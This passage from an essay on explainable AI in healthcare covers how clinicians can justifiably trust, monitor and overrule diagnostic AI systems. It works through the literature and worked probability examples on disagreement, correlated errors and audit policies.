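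The comparison with the gas law only partly supports Holm. Scientists accept the law because they have tested where it works and where it fails, and Holm acknowledges that explanations of AI must still meet that standard. The Explanation View therefore requires validating both the system and its explanations. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not clearly protect clinicians from biased models, so clinicians currently have little reason to treat a plausible heatmap as evidence that the output is right.

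Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that an explanation is easier to check when each input has a clear meaning. A clinician who learns that a patient's body mass index and blood glucose most influenced a prediction can judge whether that makes sense. The explanation might also show that the system gave no weight to a laboratory result that worries the clinician. A highlighted patch of a scan is harder to interpret. They also reject the choice between validation and explanation, because developers should validate every system thoroughly whether or not it explains its outputs.

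Gerdes (2024) takes a similar position in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*. She wants retrospective testing, prospective validation in a real clinic and an explanation that is useful in its clinical setting, even if incomplete. She accepts less explanation when the stakes are low, as with a program at a Danish hospital that scores knee osteoarthritis to help decide which patients need an MRI scan. This seems a sensible compromise, but the stakes depend on what happens after a mistake, and they are no longer low if a wrong score delays a scan for someone with a more serious condition.

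### Trust as relying without monitoring

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) defines physicians' trust in a medical AI system as the extent to which they rely on it without monitoring it. Monitoring includes any attempt to validate an output, such as discussing it with a colleague or looking for errors in the data. By this definition, a physician who says that a system is excellent but checks every output does not fully trust it.

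Good trust also requires the physician to have a justified belief that the system is reliable, and to monitor it less because of that belief. The table shows the four types of physician that Ferrario and Loi describe.

| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified belief that the system is reliable** | A trained physician who has used the system many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed it with its engineers | A careful physician who finds it useful but expects some obvious errors |
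| **No such belief** | An enthusiast who relies on colleagues' praise or an easy interface | A sceptic who started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

The trained physician and the enthusiast may behave identically on an ordinary day. They differ when a case is of a type the system handles badly, because only the trained physician knows to look more closely. The sceptic is also reasonable, since someone with no evidence about a system should check it.

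On this account, trust seems dangerous, because even a reliable system makes mistakes and a physician who has stopped checking won't notice them. Ferrario and Loi respond by distinguishing the physician's trust in the system from the patient's trust in the "AI-user dyad", meaning the physician and system together. Patients can have good reason to trust the pair partly because the physician does not trust the system completely.

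Ferrario and Loi give the example of a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The system is more accurate on average than dermatologists with the same experience, so overruling it by habit would be a mistake. The dermatologist looks at an explanation and finds that the parts of the image that most influenced the answer are far from the lesion. That is a good reason to discount this output, even though the system's average accuracy has not changed. The dermatologist found this reason by monitoring the system, so on their account the explanation makes the two more reliable together without increasing the dermatologist's trust in the system.

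They also consider the objection that monitoring can build trust, since a physician who has checked a system for months without finding problems has reason to relax. They reply that the earlier, monitored uses still did not involve trust, and that any improvement in the system must show up in independent tests. Physicians could still monitor first and relax later on this view, and clinicians seem to want this. In a study of HIV care, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians said that a system would earn their trust through gradual use alongside their normal work, and they compared it with their own clinical judgement.

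### The institution that vouches for the tool

Most clinicians cannot run a validation study or spend hours with a system's engineers. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that clinicians need an "institutional explanation" of what the developers and the hospital wanted the system to do, how clinicians took part in its design, which patients and settings it suits, and how the institution will keep it accurate. They argue that accuracy scores and heatmaps become useful only once clinicians have this background, and compare these scores and heatmaps to a surgical consent form, which reassures patients because they already trust the training, certification and oversight behind it.

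They illustrate this with a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. Doctors distrusted it because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the prediction was accurate because patients with asthma received faster and more intensive care. An accuracy score would not have resolved the confusion, and a list of influential inputs would only have confirmed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The doctors needed to know that each prediction applied only if the patient received the usual care for someone with their history. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low predicted risk could have caused the patient's death.

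Theunissen and Browning also describe a patient who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when a program predicted that another round would make her cancer less likely to return. Her doctors pressed her to accept but could not say how the program was trained, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. They could have answered these questions without understanding the program's internal calculations.

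One objection is that institutions can be wrong about their tools, and may have an interest in praising them. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate, but it performed poorly on the blurred and badly lit images that clinics produced. A sincere account of its development might have convinced the nurses who had to use it. Theunissen and Browning would answer that an adequate account has to cover on-site testing, remaining uncertainties and a schedule for audits. They discuss a model from Epic that many hospitals used early in the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which patients would deteriorate, though nobody had tested it independently. Relying on it may have been defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease, but not eight months later.

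This reply works only if someone carries out the audits. A hospital that does not check its models after launch can give little assurance about them. If it does check them, clinicians can rely on its assurance, much as they rely on the hospital laboratory without repeating its tests. The assurance is mostly about the system in general, but it can help with individual patients by stating the system's limits. For example, if a skin-cancer program was trained mainly on images of light-skinned people, the hospital can tell its doctors, who can then be more cautious about its output for patients with darker skin.

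### When the system and the clinician disagree

A simple calculation shows how general and case-specific reasons can be combined. Suppose the system and the clinician each give a yes or no answer on whether a scan shows a tumour. In local tests the system was right on 90% of scans and the clinician on 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

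In 1,000 scans, both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 20. Only the system is right on 180 (900 × 0.2), and only the clinician is right on 80 (100 × 0.8). They disagree on 260 scans, and the system is right on 180 of these:

180 / (180 + 80) ≈ 69%

If the clinician knows nothing else about the scan, the system's answer is the better bet. But suppose the clinician sees that the patient moved and the image is blurred, and the tests showed that the system is right on only 70% of such scans. In 1,000 blurred scans, only the system would be right on 140 (700 × 0.2) and only the clinician on 240 (300 × 0.8):

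140 / (140 + 240) ≈ 37%

The clinician's own answer is now more likely to be right. The 90% and 70% figures both come from testing, because no clinician could work out such rates from one patient. But earlier tests cannot show that today's scan is blurred, so someone has to notice that at the bedside. Noticing the blur justifies overruling the system only because tests have shown that blurring reduces its accuracy. Without that evidence, the clinician might be rejecting a good answer over a harmless defect. Software could detect some poor scans automatically, but it cannot detect facts it never receives, such as something the patient mentioned on the way out.

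The result also depends on the clinician still being right on 80% of blurred scans. If the clinician's accuracy falls to 65%, the system is again more likely to be right when the two disagree, with a probability of about 56%. A reader study that reported clinicians' and the system's results by image quality would provide both accuracy figures for blurred scans.

The 69% is an average over disagreements in both directions. If the disease is rare, the system's chance of being right depends heavily on the direction. Suppose 2% of patients have a tumour, and the system and the clinician are each equally accurate for patients with and without tumours. In 1,000 patients, only the system would flag about four with a tumour (20 × 0.9 × 0.2) and 78 without one (980 × 0.1 × 0.8). When the system flags a tumour and the clinician doesn't, the chance of a tumour is therefore only about 4%. When the clinician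 flags a tumour and the system doesn't, the system is right about 99% of the time.

The example also illustrates an objection that *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises to computational reliabilism. If reliability justifies belief, it seems that a clinician who disagrees with a system should trust whichever of them is more reliable, but which one that is may depend on the level at which reliability is assessed. Here the system is more reliable over all scans, but the clinician is more reliable on blurred ones.

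It seems best to use results from the group of test cases most like the patient's, but small groups give imprecise results. If the 70% came from only 30 blurred scans, the system's true accuracy on such scans could be from about 52% to 83%. At 83%, it would be slightly more accurate than the clinician, so a test this small could not show whose answer to prefer.

### When both make the same mistakes

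A system's errors and a clinician's are often correlated. A small tumour behind the heart is hard for both to detect, and a blurred scan may mislead both. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology program and the physicians who tested it were wrong on the same questions more often than chance would explain.

The next table keeps the system's accuracy at 90% and the clinician's at 80%, but changes how often both are wrong on the same scan.

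| In 1,000 scans | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 760 |
| Only the system right | 180 | 140 |
| Only the clinician right | 80 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |
| System right when they disagree | 69% | 78% |
| Both wrong when they agree | 2.7% | 7.3% |

When the system and the clinician disagree, shared errors do not change whose answer is more likely to be right. On a yes-or-no question, the scans that only the system gets right outnumber those that only the clinician gets right by 100, however many errors they share, because that is how many more scans the system gets right overall. Assuming that their errors are independent causes a more serious mistake when they agree, because the clinician will expect 2.7% of the answers they agree on to be wrong, when the real figure is 7.3%.

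Agreement is even weaker evidence if the clinician saw the system's output first, because the clinician may have adopted it. Judging the case before seeing the output avoids that problem, but the clinician and the system may still make the same error.

### Good reasons to check less

Checking takes time, so clinicians and hospitals will want to do less of it once a system has a good record. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, warn that a design that improves accuracy only through constant monitoring or long deliberation may shift the burden onto its users. This burden is a reason to look for less demanding ways to check, but it is not evidence that a system is reliable.

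Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who stops checking a system because a new feature displays statistics about its training data, and they treat this as overtrust. A physician who has no time to check, or is not allowed to, also lacks justified trust, because the lack of monitoring has nothing to do with the system's reliability.

Personal experience is better evidence, but it can lead clinicians to trust the system too little or too much. Clinicians who judge the system by how often it agrees with them may underrate it. In the example with independent errors, the system and the clinician agree on 74% of scans, although the system is right on 90%. Clinicians may also overrate the system because they don't notice all its errors. By the rule of three, a clinician who checked 300 outputs and found no serious errors could put the upper limit on the rate of serious errors at 1%. If the clinician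 would notice only 60% of serious errors, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

A record of how the clinician and the system perform together gives firmer grounds for trust. A human-AI team achieves complementarity when it makes fewer errors than either the human or the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past complementarity as one indicator that the team is a reliable source of answers, which extends Durán's reliabilism from the program to the people who use it. They acknowledge that the record is only available afterwards and that a clinician cannot use it to decide whom to believe about today's patient. A good average can also hide poor results for some patients, and a clinician and a system that both perform poorly can achieve complementarity by doing only slightly better together.

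Such a record can show which checks are worth keeping. Suppose that a fifth of scans are blurred and the system is right on 70% of them. To be right on 90% of all scans, it must be right on 95% of the sharp ones (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%). If the clinician is right on 80% of scans of either kind, the hospital could accept the system's answer on sharp scans and the clinician's on blurred ones. The share of right answers would then be:

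0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

This policy is better than the system or the clinician alone, and the clinician has to read only one scan in five. Someone must still sort the scans, and each scan placed in the wrong group would reduce the gain. The policy would also be wrong if the errors on sharp scans were much more harmful than other errors, for example if most of them were missed cancers. A hospital might then keep a second reader for all scans. The law may also require some human oversight regardless of the figures.

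A good reason to check less starts with results from the hospital's own patients, broken down by the kinds of cases it wants to check less. The results should include enough cases to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious errors. They should also show whether the existing check corrects more errors than it adds. Reaching a set number of patients, which triggers less review in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, is not enough by itself.

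The hospital also needs a way to notice if the reason for trusting the system stops being true. Clinicians can't report errors on sharp scans they no longer read, so the hospital would have to give them a random sample to read without seeing the system's output, then compare both answers with later diagnoses. If the hospital gets a new scanner or the maker updates the software, the 95% may no longer apply, and clinicians should go back to reading every scan until new tests support that figure.
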